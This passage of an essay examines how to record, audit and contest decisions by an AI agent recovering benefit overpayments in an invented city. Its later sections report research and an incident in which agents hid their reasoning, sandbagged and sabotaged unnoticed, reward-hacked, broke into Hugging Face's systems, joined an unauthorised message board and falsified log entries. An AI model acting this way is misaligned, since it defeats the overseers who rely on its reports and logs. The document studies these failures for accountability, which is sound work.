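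The household with £100 left after rent could repay its £900 at £75 a month, which would mean a hard year, or at £25 a month, which would keep it in debt for three years. Both plans cover the rent and return the public's money. An agent told to follow the recorded reasons will still propose one of the plans, and it can truthfully cite a reason, such as clearing the debt sooner. But that reason doesn't explain why clearing the debt sooner matters more than lower monthly payments.

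Kozlovski argues that existing accounts of tracking, the condition that a system responds to the relevant human reasons, don't deal with this problem. Veluwenkamp wants systems to track good reasons, but good reasons often leave a choice open. A moral operating domain, which limits the situations and reasons a system has to consider, can still contain unresolved choices. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale could settle every conflict if each reason had a numerical value, but there may be no unit for measuring reasons. Kozlovski imagines a commander whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, and who might negotiate with them or punish them. Software could score every consideration and calculate a "best" response, but the scores would be more precise than the reasons justify.

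Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that their scale ranks reasons by their distance from an action, so it needs an order but no unit of measurement. That answers the objection about measurement, but the ranking still doesn't help the agent choose between £75 and £25, because both plans serve the same distant aims.

A defender of tracking could also say that a system only needs to stay within the options that reasons allow. The agent would then pass the test with either plan. But if the record doesn't settle which plan thousands of tenants get, the engineer who chose a default setting may be the one who decides. It also becomes harder for anybody to answer for the result. Kozlovski gives the example of a system that recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. The doctor can't justify the recommendation by naming one factor that favoured the first patient if others favoured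 the second.

People can make the choice by fixing a more precise standard beforehand, for example that repayment should take no longer than a year if the tenant can afford it. The standard is partly arbitrary, but it is public and has an author. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person can instead create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, the tenant seems better placed to choose than the agent, since the tenant will live with the plan. Others argue that a system should make no recommendation in these cases. Kozlovski warns that such a system might be of little use if these cases are common. His cases are hypothetical, and he calls for real examples to show what difference the problem makes in practice.

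### Whose intention the record holds

Doyle wrote her record alone, but the council may have to decide on a new limit when it expires. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued, in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, that a legislature has no single intention behind its laws. Each member has their own aims, and a majority vote doesn't necessarily combine them into a coherent one. Suppose the council has three groups of equal size, with these preferences:

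| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to protect tenants | 10% limit | Flat £50 | 20% limit |
| Wants a simple system | Flat £50 | 20% limit | 10% limit |
| Wants faster recovery | 20% limit | 10% limit | Flat £50 |

Two groups prefer 10% to £50, two prefer £50 to 20%, and two prefer 20% to 10%. The result depends on the order of the votes. If the chair first puts £50 against 20%, £50 wins and then loses to 10%. If the chair starts with 10% against £50, 10% wins and then loses to 20%. An agent could not work out which limit the council "really" wanted, because the council as a whole had no preferred limit.

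Councillors can also vote for the same limit for different reasons. One may support 10% to keep families in their homes, and another to save the city the cost of evictions. If evicting a family would cost less than its debt, these reasons conflict, and the agent can't tell from the limit alone which to follow.

Shepsle's argument is strongest against guessing at intentions that nobody wrote down. If the council votes on its reasons as well as its limit, the agent can follow those reasons, much as courts can hold officials to the reasons they gave. The order of votes may still affect which reasons win. Councillors may also agree on something vague, such as "fair recovery", because each group expects the agent to read it their way. Shepsle and colleagues note that ambiguity makes it easier for legislators to agree on a law. Courts or later laws can resolve the ambiguity in a parliament's law,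 but in the city the agent would resolve it itself, 4,000 times a month.

### Intent that goes out of date

A record can also keep its authors in charge after they have left or circumstances have changed. In constitutional law, people call this the dead hand of the past. Coan and Surden (2025) list it, along with the difficulty of amendment, among the things that set constitutional interpretation apart. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law expire after 19 years. Madison replied that this would unsettle property and risk a gap between one set of laws and the next. Rule by past authors also lets people plan around rules they expect to last.

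Doyle's record expires after less than six months, so its authors' decisions can't stay in force for long just because nobody changes them. But Madison's objection still applies. If the council can't agree on a renewal by 30 June, the agent starts no new deductions and cases accumulate. A group that wants looser limits could threaten to block the renewal unless it gets them. A busy council could also renew the record without reading it.

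Scheduled review avoids the gap because the record stays in force while people examine it. But they may review it late or treat the review as a formality. With a review every three months, the agent could handle about 12,000 cases on a false assumption before the next review was due. The city could add triggers for an early review, such as a rise in rents or a run of successful appeals.

Amendment lets people act as soon as they notice a problem. If it's too easy, an official under pressure can loosen a limit to help this year's budget. If it's too hard, staff may tell the agent to reinterpret the old wording, which changes the policy without a vote. Doyle's rules are meant to avoid both dangers. She can tighten a limit alone, but only the council can loosen one. This favours tenants who owe money over taxpayers who want it back, and the council should decide whether it wants that. Each amendment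 also needs a rule for cases already under way. Otherwise an auditor may judge a February deduction by a limit Doyle set in March.

A new model can have the same effect as an amendment to the record. If the supplier replaces a model that reads limits narrowly with one that reads them broadly, the agent's treatment of the tenant with the energy credit could suddenly change. Courts limit such shifts by following precedent, and the city could give each new model a file of past cases with the officials' decisions. The evidence that this would work is mixed. Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on the models they tested. The city would do better to hold back some of the decided cases, retest each new model on them, and let it handle tenants only once it decides those cases as the officials did.

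## Can an auditor establish why a system acted?

In June 2027 an auditor asks why the invented city's agent took £140 from a tenant's benefit in February. Since then Margaret Doyle has tightened a limit, the tenant has changed jobs and the supplier has replaced the model that made the decision. The auditor depends on the records the city kept at the time. Asking the agent won't help much, because the new model would produce a plausible account from whatever material it received.

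An auditor with good records can establish which instruction was in force, which facts the agent had read and who had authorised it to act. Establishing what happened inside the model is much harder, and the model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of it.

### Audits and reviewable processes

An audit is a systematic, independent check of a system against standards set beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* distinguishes auditability, which makes such a check possible, from transparency and explainability. A system is transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can understand how it reaches its outputs. The city could publish all its agent's code and still have no record of the income figure the agent used in February. An auditor who had that figure could check the deduction against the 10% limit without understanding the model.

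The city's own auditors can find faults early, but outsiders often doubt their independence, partly because organisations seldom publish what internal auditors find. Outsiders tend to trust external auditors more, but if those auditors arrive only after the agent has started work, tenants bear the consequences of any fault until somebody corrects it.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, worked out what an organisation should record so that others can review an automated decision. They took their approach from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge who reviews an official's decision asks whether the official considered all the relevant information, left out irrelevant information and got the facts right, but mostly doesn't ask whether the decision was the best one. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach to the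 whole process around an automated decision, from the first idea for the system to the investigation of its errors.

| Stage | Steps | Records in the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | Why the council wanted an agent, which risks it considered, what the supplier must disclose |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | What the supplier tested and which approaches it rejected |
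| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the agent read and did, and what happened to the tenant |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found and who received the records |

The breadth matters because a fault often lies outside the model. Suppose the agent starts a deduction while a tenant's appeal is open because a clerk entered the appeal three days late, though the agent read the appeals register correctly. A log that covered only the agent would lead the auditor to look for the fault in the software. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead like this, and they insist on recording what happens rather than relying on written procedures. Doyle's record assumes that staff register each appeal on the day it arrives, so the auditor needs both the arrival and registration dates.

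Cobbe and colleagues don't recommend recording everything. Irrelevant detail can overwhelm reviewers, and a log of tenants' debts, rents and bills would harm the tenants if it leaked. Each record should be relevant to the person who will use it, accurate, no more detailed than the purpose requires, and comprehensible. Even good records don't help people who can't get access to them. They mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system belonged to another company that claimed it as intellectual property.

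### What a log has to connect

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, an instruction or an action. To show the provenance of February's deduction, the log would need to connect it to an instruction, the evidence and a person.

| Link | What the log holds | Entry for the £140 deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent did, when, and what the receiving system confirmed | £140 deducted on 12 February 2027, with the payment system's confirmation |
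| Instruction | The version of the record in force and the clauses that applied | Record of 18 January, both hard limits and the guidance on rent |
| Evidence | Each value the agent read, its source and the time of reading | Income of £1,600 from payroll; £350 left after rent and essential bills; no open appeal |
| System | The versions and settings of the model and other software | The supplier's January model and the Enforcer's current rules |
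| Checks | The result of each check, including proposals that failed | £200 denied by the code; £140 allowed at both stages |
| Person | Who authorised the mandate, and who decided any escalated question | Margaret Doyle; no escalation |
| Consequences | What followed | Letter sent on 12 February; March rent paid |

The log should copy the income figure, because a link to the payroll record would show the auditor what the tenant earns in June. Failed proposals are useful too, because an agent that proposes £200, then £190, then £180, until the code accepts one, is probably looking for the largest permitted sum and not considering what the tenant can afford. The entry for the person who gave approval must identify an individual. If six officials share a login, the log shows only that one of them approved something.

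In the May 2026 position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues argue that agents need records of this kind because auditing each component separately misses faults that arise when the components work together. In the city, one component might estimate incomes accurately enough for most tenants, a second might collect money promptly, and a third might send letters within a week. Each could pass its own audit, yet together they could take too much from a tenant before she receives the letter that would let her correct the estimate.

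Hu and colleagues want the record to support a measure of how much each party contributed to a harm. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if somebody removed or neutralised that party's decisions and left the rest alone:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without the party's decisions)

Suppose the supplier's software overstated a tenant's income, and she had a 60% chance of falling behind with her rent. If the supplier had used the current payroll record, the risk would have been 20%, so the supplier's contribution is 40 percentage points. If the benefits office had carried out its three-monthly check of assumptions on time, the risk would have been 30%, so the office's contribution is 30 points. The contributions add up to 70 points, more than the 60% risk itself, because either step would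 have prevented some of the same harm.

A party is responsible for its contribution only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge this by what a well-informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a supplier can't avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. Responsibility is then proportional to contribution, and any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as a regulator. If the supplier and the benefits office could both have foreseen the arrears, these definitions set the ratio of their responsibility at four to three. Somebody still has to decide how much responsibility the two carry together and how much is left for the regulator.

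Nobody can observe κ directly, as Hu and colleagues accept. Investigators would have to estimate it, for example by running the case again with one decision changed. A rerun could show that the agent would have deducted £60 instead of £150 with the right income figure, but only data about tenants could show how many people in her position would have missed their rent.

Hu and colleagues also want systems to produce provenance continuously, so that somebody can intercept a harmful sequence before it is complete, which an auditor who comes later cannot do. Without that, they write, provenance becomes merely "a forensic instrument". A city that gives up the veto accepts that it can examine a deduction only after it is taken, though it can still use the log to change the next one.

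### How chained hashes reveal altered entries

An auditor must also know that nobody has changed the log since February. The cryptographic hashes in Haryanto's design help with this. Each is a short code that software calculates from an entry's text, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that gives the same code. In a chained log, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. With codes shortened to four characters, part of February's log might look like this:

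| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes £200 | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | Code denies £200 | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | Agent proposes £140 | 9a07 | e35b |
| 4 | Code allows £140 | e35b | 71d2 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide the fact that the agent first asked for too much.

1. They change £200 to £150 in entry 1. The software now calculates a different hash for it, say b8f4.
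2. Entry 2 still contains 4c1e, so the two entries no longer match.
3. The forger replaces 4c1e with b8f4 in entry 2, which changes that entry's own hash and breaks the link to entry 3.
4. The forger has to recalculate every later entry in turn, until the whole chain matches again.
5. The last hash is no longer 71d2. An auditor who received 71d2 in February can see that the log has changed.

The last step works only if someone holds a copy of the old hash that the forger can't alter. If the city keeps the only copy, a person with full access can rewrite the entire chain and leave no mismatch. The city could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor could then detect later changes to anything logged up to that point, and the hash would reveal nothing about the tenants. Someone could still alter the current day's entries undetected until that evening's hash was sent.

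A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If payroll wrongly lists the tenant's income as £1,600, the hash will still match. It will also match if the agent writes that it consulted the appeals register when it didn't. The second fault is easier to prevent, because the software that reads the register can write the entry itself, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account.

A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Deleting entry 3 would break the link between entries 2 and 4, but if entry 3 had never existed, the chain would be intact. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unlogged action never receives a number. The auditor needs a second source that the agent doesn't control. If the payment system lists 4,000 deductions and the log has 3,994, six deductions need explaining. The auditor would similarly need to compare the logged letters to tenants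 with the email system's records.

### How many cases to check

Even a complete and accurate log helps only if somebody reads enough of it. Suppose 20 of the agent's 4,000 monthly cases, or 0.5%, are wrong. Each case picked at random has a 0.995 chance of being right, so an auditor who checks n of them has a 1 − 0.995ⁿ chance of finding at least one error.

| Cases sampled | Chance of finding at least one error | Errors expected in the sample | Time at six minutes a case |
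|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33% | 0.4 | 8 hours |
| 240 | 70% | 1.2 | 24 hours |
| 600 | 95% | 3 | 60 hours |

(The formula assumes that the auditor could pick the same case twice. Without repeats, the chance for 600 cases is about 96%.)

An auditor who checks 80 cases will probably miss a fault that affects 20 tenants a month. If all 80 are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.7% of cases are wrong, so a fault could still affect nearly 150 tenants a month. Checking 600 cases and finding no errors would lower that limit to 0.5%.

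Six minutes is enough to compare figures with a limit, but not to follow how the agent worked. If each log were as long as the 7,230-word one Passi and Singh described, an auditor reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes for one case and about 290 hours for 600. The city turned to records partly to avoid 400 hours of review a month. Auditors could check the figures in all 600 cases and read the full log only where something looks wrong, but they might then accept a correct sum reached by a bad method, like the laboratory agent's answer about fruit flies.

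The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the chance of finding any in a sample of 600 cases falls to about 78%. If the fault persists, checking 80 cases a month for eight months gives roughly the same chance of finding it as checking 600 at once, but by then it has affected 160 cases.

Auditors are more likely to find errors if they have some idea where to look. Suppose 200 of the month's cases involve tenants whose income has just changed, and 16 of the 20 errors are among them. A random sample of 40 from that group would include at least one error with a probability of about 96%. The city should also sample at random from all cases, because auditors who look only where they expect trouble won't discover other kinds of error. Once they find one wrong case, they can search the whole log for others with the same cause, such as every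 deduction that relied on a payroll entry more than a month old.

### Can the model's stated reasons serve as the record?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they act. A saved chain of thought records why the agent chose £140 only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the reasons it contains are the ones that produced the model's behaviour.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers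 also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards for wrong answers by exploiting a flaw. It exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

If the city's agent behaved the same way, its log might attribute a deduction to the tenant's income when the deciding factor was a careless phrase in a caseworker's note. However, the experiment used models that are now old, and a model doesn't need to write anything down to follow a hint. Longer tasks may force it to write out more of its reasoning.

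The problem persists in newer models. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can omit many influences and still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

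Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. The company found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. So the results show that a reader can rely less on the absence of warning signs in Astra's reasoning, but not that its ordinary reasoning is false. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "a substantial decrease" from the model's system card.

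An entry that OpenAI added to the card on 9 September illustrates the same difficulty. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI clarified that it currently measures metagaming only where the model writes this reasoning down. A model that stopped writing about its graders would therefore score better, whether or not they still influenced it.

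Researchers had warned that this source of evidence might not last. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026). The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take this design further, until people could no longer read the reasoning steps at all, though they didn't necessarily blame it for Astra's results.

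An auditor can still test the stated reasons. Suppose the agent wrote that it took £140 rather than £160 because of the tenant's heating costs. The auditor can run the case again 20 times with those costs and 20 times without them. If the proposed deductions are much the same, heating probably made no difference. But it might have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient alone, so the auditor should also remove the other facts the agent cited, separately and together. These tests require the January model, so if the city wants them, its contract must oblige the supplier to keep old versions available.

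### Explanations and reasons

Some methods are meant to explain a model's output without relying on the model's own account, for example by estimating how much each input influenced the result. Graff argues that such methods do not supply reasons. A method might establish that a tenant's postcode raised her deduction by £30. That may correctly explain what the model did, but it doesn't justify taking £30 more from her, and a tenant who asks why she has to pay usually wants a justification.

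This is a serious objection to presenting such a list as the city's reasons. It is a weaker objection to a log of actions, because much of an audit doesn't depend on the model's reasons. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, but courts still find decisions unlawful because of how officials made them. Cobbe and colleagues think courts could review automated decisions the same way, mostly without an explanation of how the model works. If the log shows that the agent used last year's income, the auditor already knows that the deduction was based on a wrong fact. If the agent took 12% when the limit was 10%, the deduction broke the limit whatever the agent's reasoning was.

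The reply is weaker when a decision stays within the limits but may depend on something improper. The agent might take £140 from tenants in one district and £90 from similar tenants in another. The log would show that the agent had read both postcodes, but not whether they affected the amounts. The auditor could reveal an improper influence by rerunning the cases with only the postcode changed, much as with heating costs. The justification for a proper deduction still has to come from the reasons Doyle and the council adopted.

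### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to establish why AI agents acted as they did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

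OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the records showed that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them, and so work out which agents had made proposals and which had taken them up. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the matching action in a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

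They also learned a good deal about motives. An AI analyst classified the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted to learn about or access the program that would score their work, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the investigators also found many passages in which agents acknowledged that they were acting outside their task.

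Such candour suggests that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it isn't a complete record of what caused an agent's actions. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their actions, and many looked for ways to falsify them. They seemed much less concerned that anyone would read their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. A city that punished its agent in training for writing down bad reasons might therefore get logs that contain fewer bad reasons but are less informative.

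In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the log recorded a different action from the one the agent had carried out. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot once somebody looked, but METR could not rule out subtler ones and knew its search had missed some cases. These falsified actions support the warning about hashes, because even if OpenAI had chained the log entries perfectly, a false entry would still have matched its hash.

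Other evidence was missing. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system where agents had been leaving messages, which erased those messages. METR saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was lost. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

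Their understanding also depended on how OpenAI selected the records. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set. They revised their report substantially after reading the larger set. For example, they discovered that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. An auditor could make similar mistakes if the city supplied only cases that looked suspicious.

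Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them all. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used around $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free and produced over a thousand pages. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

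The investigators also could not rerun events under changed conditions, because about 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the most direct way to test whether the agents' stated motives were real.

OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed seven questions with METR. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those it noted. It also admitted that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.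 The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both, and that it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The attack ended on 13 July, the investigators arrived on 29 July, and METR published its report on 26 August. The report and the pauses in training that followed the attack could help people prevent another incident, but they could not undo the intrusion.

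### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the requirement would apply to an agent like the invented city's if the city were in the EU.

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
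- **Article 19** requires the provider, here the supplier, to keep the automatic logs that it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** places a similar duty on the deployer, here the city, for the logs under its own control, with the same minimum.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those that reclaim benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules. Separate transitional rules cover systems already in use. Doyle's record expires in June 2027, so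 the agent could work under it for its full term before the logging duties begin.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record the time of each use and identify the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't explicitly require a benefits agent's log to contain the income figure as the agent read it, the clause that applied or the proposals that failed. It doesn't require chained hashes either.

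Six months is also short for a dispute about housing. If the agent deducts too much on 12 February and the tenant falls behind with her rent, she may not face eviction until September. Under the six-month minimum, the city could have deleted the log in August. The city should keep each log for at least as long as a tenant can challenge the decision, and should stop any scheduled deletion as soon as she does.

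## How can people contest what a system did?

An auditor who samples the log may never open the February case in which the agent took £140 from a tenant's benefit, but the tenant knows about it. She also knows what she earned that month and whether she could still pay her rent, and the log may be wrong about both.

Writers disagree about how much a right to challenge should include. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that somebody revoke a decision. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues want a system to be open to human intervention from the design stage onwards, and the people who run it to exchange arguments with the people it affects. A city could satisfy the narrower definition by sending the tenant a full explanation, even if it then ignored her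 reply. For her challenge to change anything, she also needs an independent reviewer and a remedy, and the city has to correct whatever caused the mistake.

### Notice and access to the record

The tenant learned of the deduction from a letter the agent sent on 12 February, the day it took the money. Under Margaret Doyle's record, no deduction may start while a tenant has an appeal open. If the letter had gone out two weeks earlier, the tenant could have appealed at once and kept her money until the city decided the appeal. The appeal would have given her a temporary veto over her own case. Some tenants would appeal only to delay repayment, so the city would have to decide appeals quickly.

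A notice should also make it easy to contest the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for clear rules on who may challenge, a simple way to file, plain language about people's rights and support for those affected. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) points out that in administrative law a person needs standing, a recognised right to bring the challenge. The tenant would have standing, but her landlord might not, even though he loses rent if she falls behind. A taxpayer who thinks the agent recovers too little might not have it either.

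Next she needs to see the record. Alfrink and colleagues want people to learn both how the system reached a decision and why the organisation considers it a good one. This tenant would need the income figure of £1,600, the limits and guidance in force in February, and the reasons for them, all of which would fit on two pages.

### Four grounds for a challenge

With those two pages, the tenant could object to the deduction in four different ways, depending on what went wrong.

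| Ground | Her case | What she needs from the city |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | Payroll listed £1,600, but she had lost shifts and took home £1,300, so the agent could take £130 at most | The income figure the agent used |
| A limit was misapplied | She appealed on 10 February and the register showed it, but the agent still started the deduction on 12 February | The limit, and what the agent read in the register |
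| The limit defeats its reason | She appealed on 20 February. The limit only forbids *starting* a deduction during an appeal, so the agent kept taking £140 a month while she waited | The reason for the limit |
| The reason is unacceptable | She lives alone. The agent takes more from her than from a similar couple with children, because the recorded reason mentions a family losing its home | The reason, and somebody with the power to change it |

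The first two grounds don't depend on recorded reasons. A payslip proves the first, and the wording of the limit and the date of her appeal prove the second.

On the third ground, the agent did what the limit allowed. But Doyle recorded that a tenant who wins an appeal should not have gone without the money in the meantime, and this tenant is going without it. If Doyle hadn't recorded that reason, the tenant could still call the arrangement harsh, and a sympathetic reviewer might guess the limit's purpose. But the city could then reply that the limit was meant to save staff from setting up deductions they might have to cancel, and that letting an existing deduction continue fits that purpose. The tenant can hold the city to its reason only if the city wrote it down beforehand.

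She can't use the fourth ground without recorded reasons, because she can't object to a reason that nobody has disclosed. Even if she found out that she was paying more than the couple, she wouldn't know whether this was the city's policy or a fault in the agent. Doyle's record specifies who may change the aim, the limits and the guidance, but not who may change a reason, so a reviewer who agreed with her would have nowhere to send the case. The council is the obvious choice to have the power to change reasons, since it already controls the aim.

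### What evidence should reverse a decision?

A person with grounds to contest a decision still needs evidence. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) worked out formally which evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and learns what to change in their life to get a different one.

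Their account concerns yes-or-no decisions that depend on something nobody can yet observe. In the city, this could be whether a tenant will still pay her rent after a deduction. Let y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't, and let a decision of 1 mean that the agent takes the money. There are then three versions of the decision:

- The normatively correct decision is d\* = y. The agent takes money only from tenants who will still pay their rent.
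- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the true facts about the tenant, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those facts will pay, and τ is the threshold the city has chosen, such as 90%.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the facts in the city's files, and p̂ is the model's estimate.

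"Normatively correct" means only that the decision fits the decision-maker's own principles, which may be bad. The tenant has grounds to contest the actual decision if it differs from either of the other two.

Standard methods for explaining a model's output seldom prove that a decision was wrong. One such method produces a counterfactual, a small change in the facts that would have changed the decision. It might show that the agent would have deducted nothing from the tenant if she had earned £1,590 instead of £1,600. She may reasonably think that £10 shouldn't make such a difference. If she is right, the agent's decision is wrong for one of the two incomes, but that could be £1,590, in which case the deduction from her was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. When an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows at most that the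 model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can help more in contesting a decision. The simplest is evidence that the system used a wrong fact. If the model's estimate falls from 95% to 80% when somebody enters the tenant's true income, the decision should change. To find such errors, people need to see the data about themselves and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

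Disagreement between equally accurate models is another good reason for somebody to review a case, though it doesn't establish which answer is right. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices could have given them a different model with the same overall accuracy. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 70 would take the tenant's money while 30 would not. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The city couldn't train 100 versions of its supplier's language model, but it could run her case through several models as a rougher test.

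The last kind is evidence that the system never considered. For example, the tenant's sister, who pays half the rent, may be about to move out. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence contain no more mistakes on average, as long as the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. The proof treats both kinds of mistake (here, taking money from a tenant who then misses the rent and sparing one who could have paid) as equally bad, which suits a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. Suppose 200 tenants each have a 92% chance of paying their rent. The agent takes money from all of them, and about 16 miss their rent. New evidence splits them into 100 tenants with a 99% chance and 100 with an 85% chance. The agent now takes money only from the first group, where one tenant misses the rent, and spares the second, where 85 could have paid. The number of mistakes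 has risen from 16 to 86, but 15 fewer tenants are in arrears. The extra evidence is still worth having if the city thinks arrears are much worse than slow repayment, as its threshold of 90% implies.

This account covers wrong facts well. It also comes close to covering the third ground, because it holds decision-makers to their own principles, and a tenant can learn those principles from a record of intent. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out the fourth, though they acknowledge that people can contest the principles or the threshold on ethical grounds.

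### What the reviewer needs

A review usually starts inside the organisation that made the decision. *Designing for Contestation* asks whether a review by an algorithm would simply produce the same decision again. It probably would in the tenant's case, since an agent that reads £1,600 from payroll again will propose much the same deduction. The reviewer should therefore be a person with some distance from the original decision. Peter Hall decides the cases that the agent escalates, and Doyle wrote the limits, so neither should hear the appeal. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the organisation whose system is challenged shouldn't be able to choose which cases the reviewer may hear or to withhold the record.

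Even an independent reviewer can end up repeating what the system concluded. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, call people epistemically dependent on a system if they would find it difficult to check its output independently. Understanding how the system works doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. A person can fully understand an algorithm that decides by tossing a coin and still not know whether its answer is right.

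Their remedy is to give people defeaters, information that counts against the system's conclusion. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in the particular case. If the payroll feed failed on 11 February, the figure of £1,600 may still be correct, but nobody should rely on it. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a bank statement showing that the tenant had only £60 left after paying her rent.

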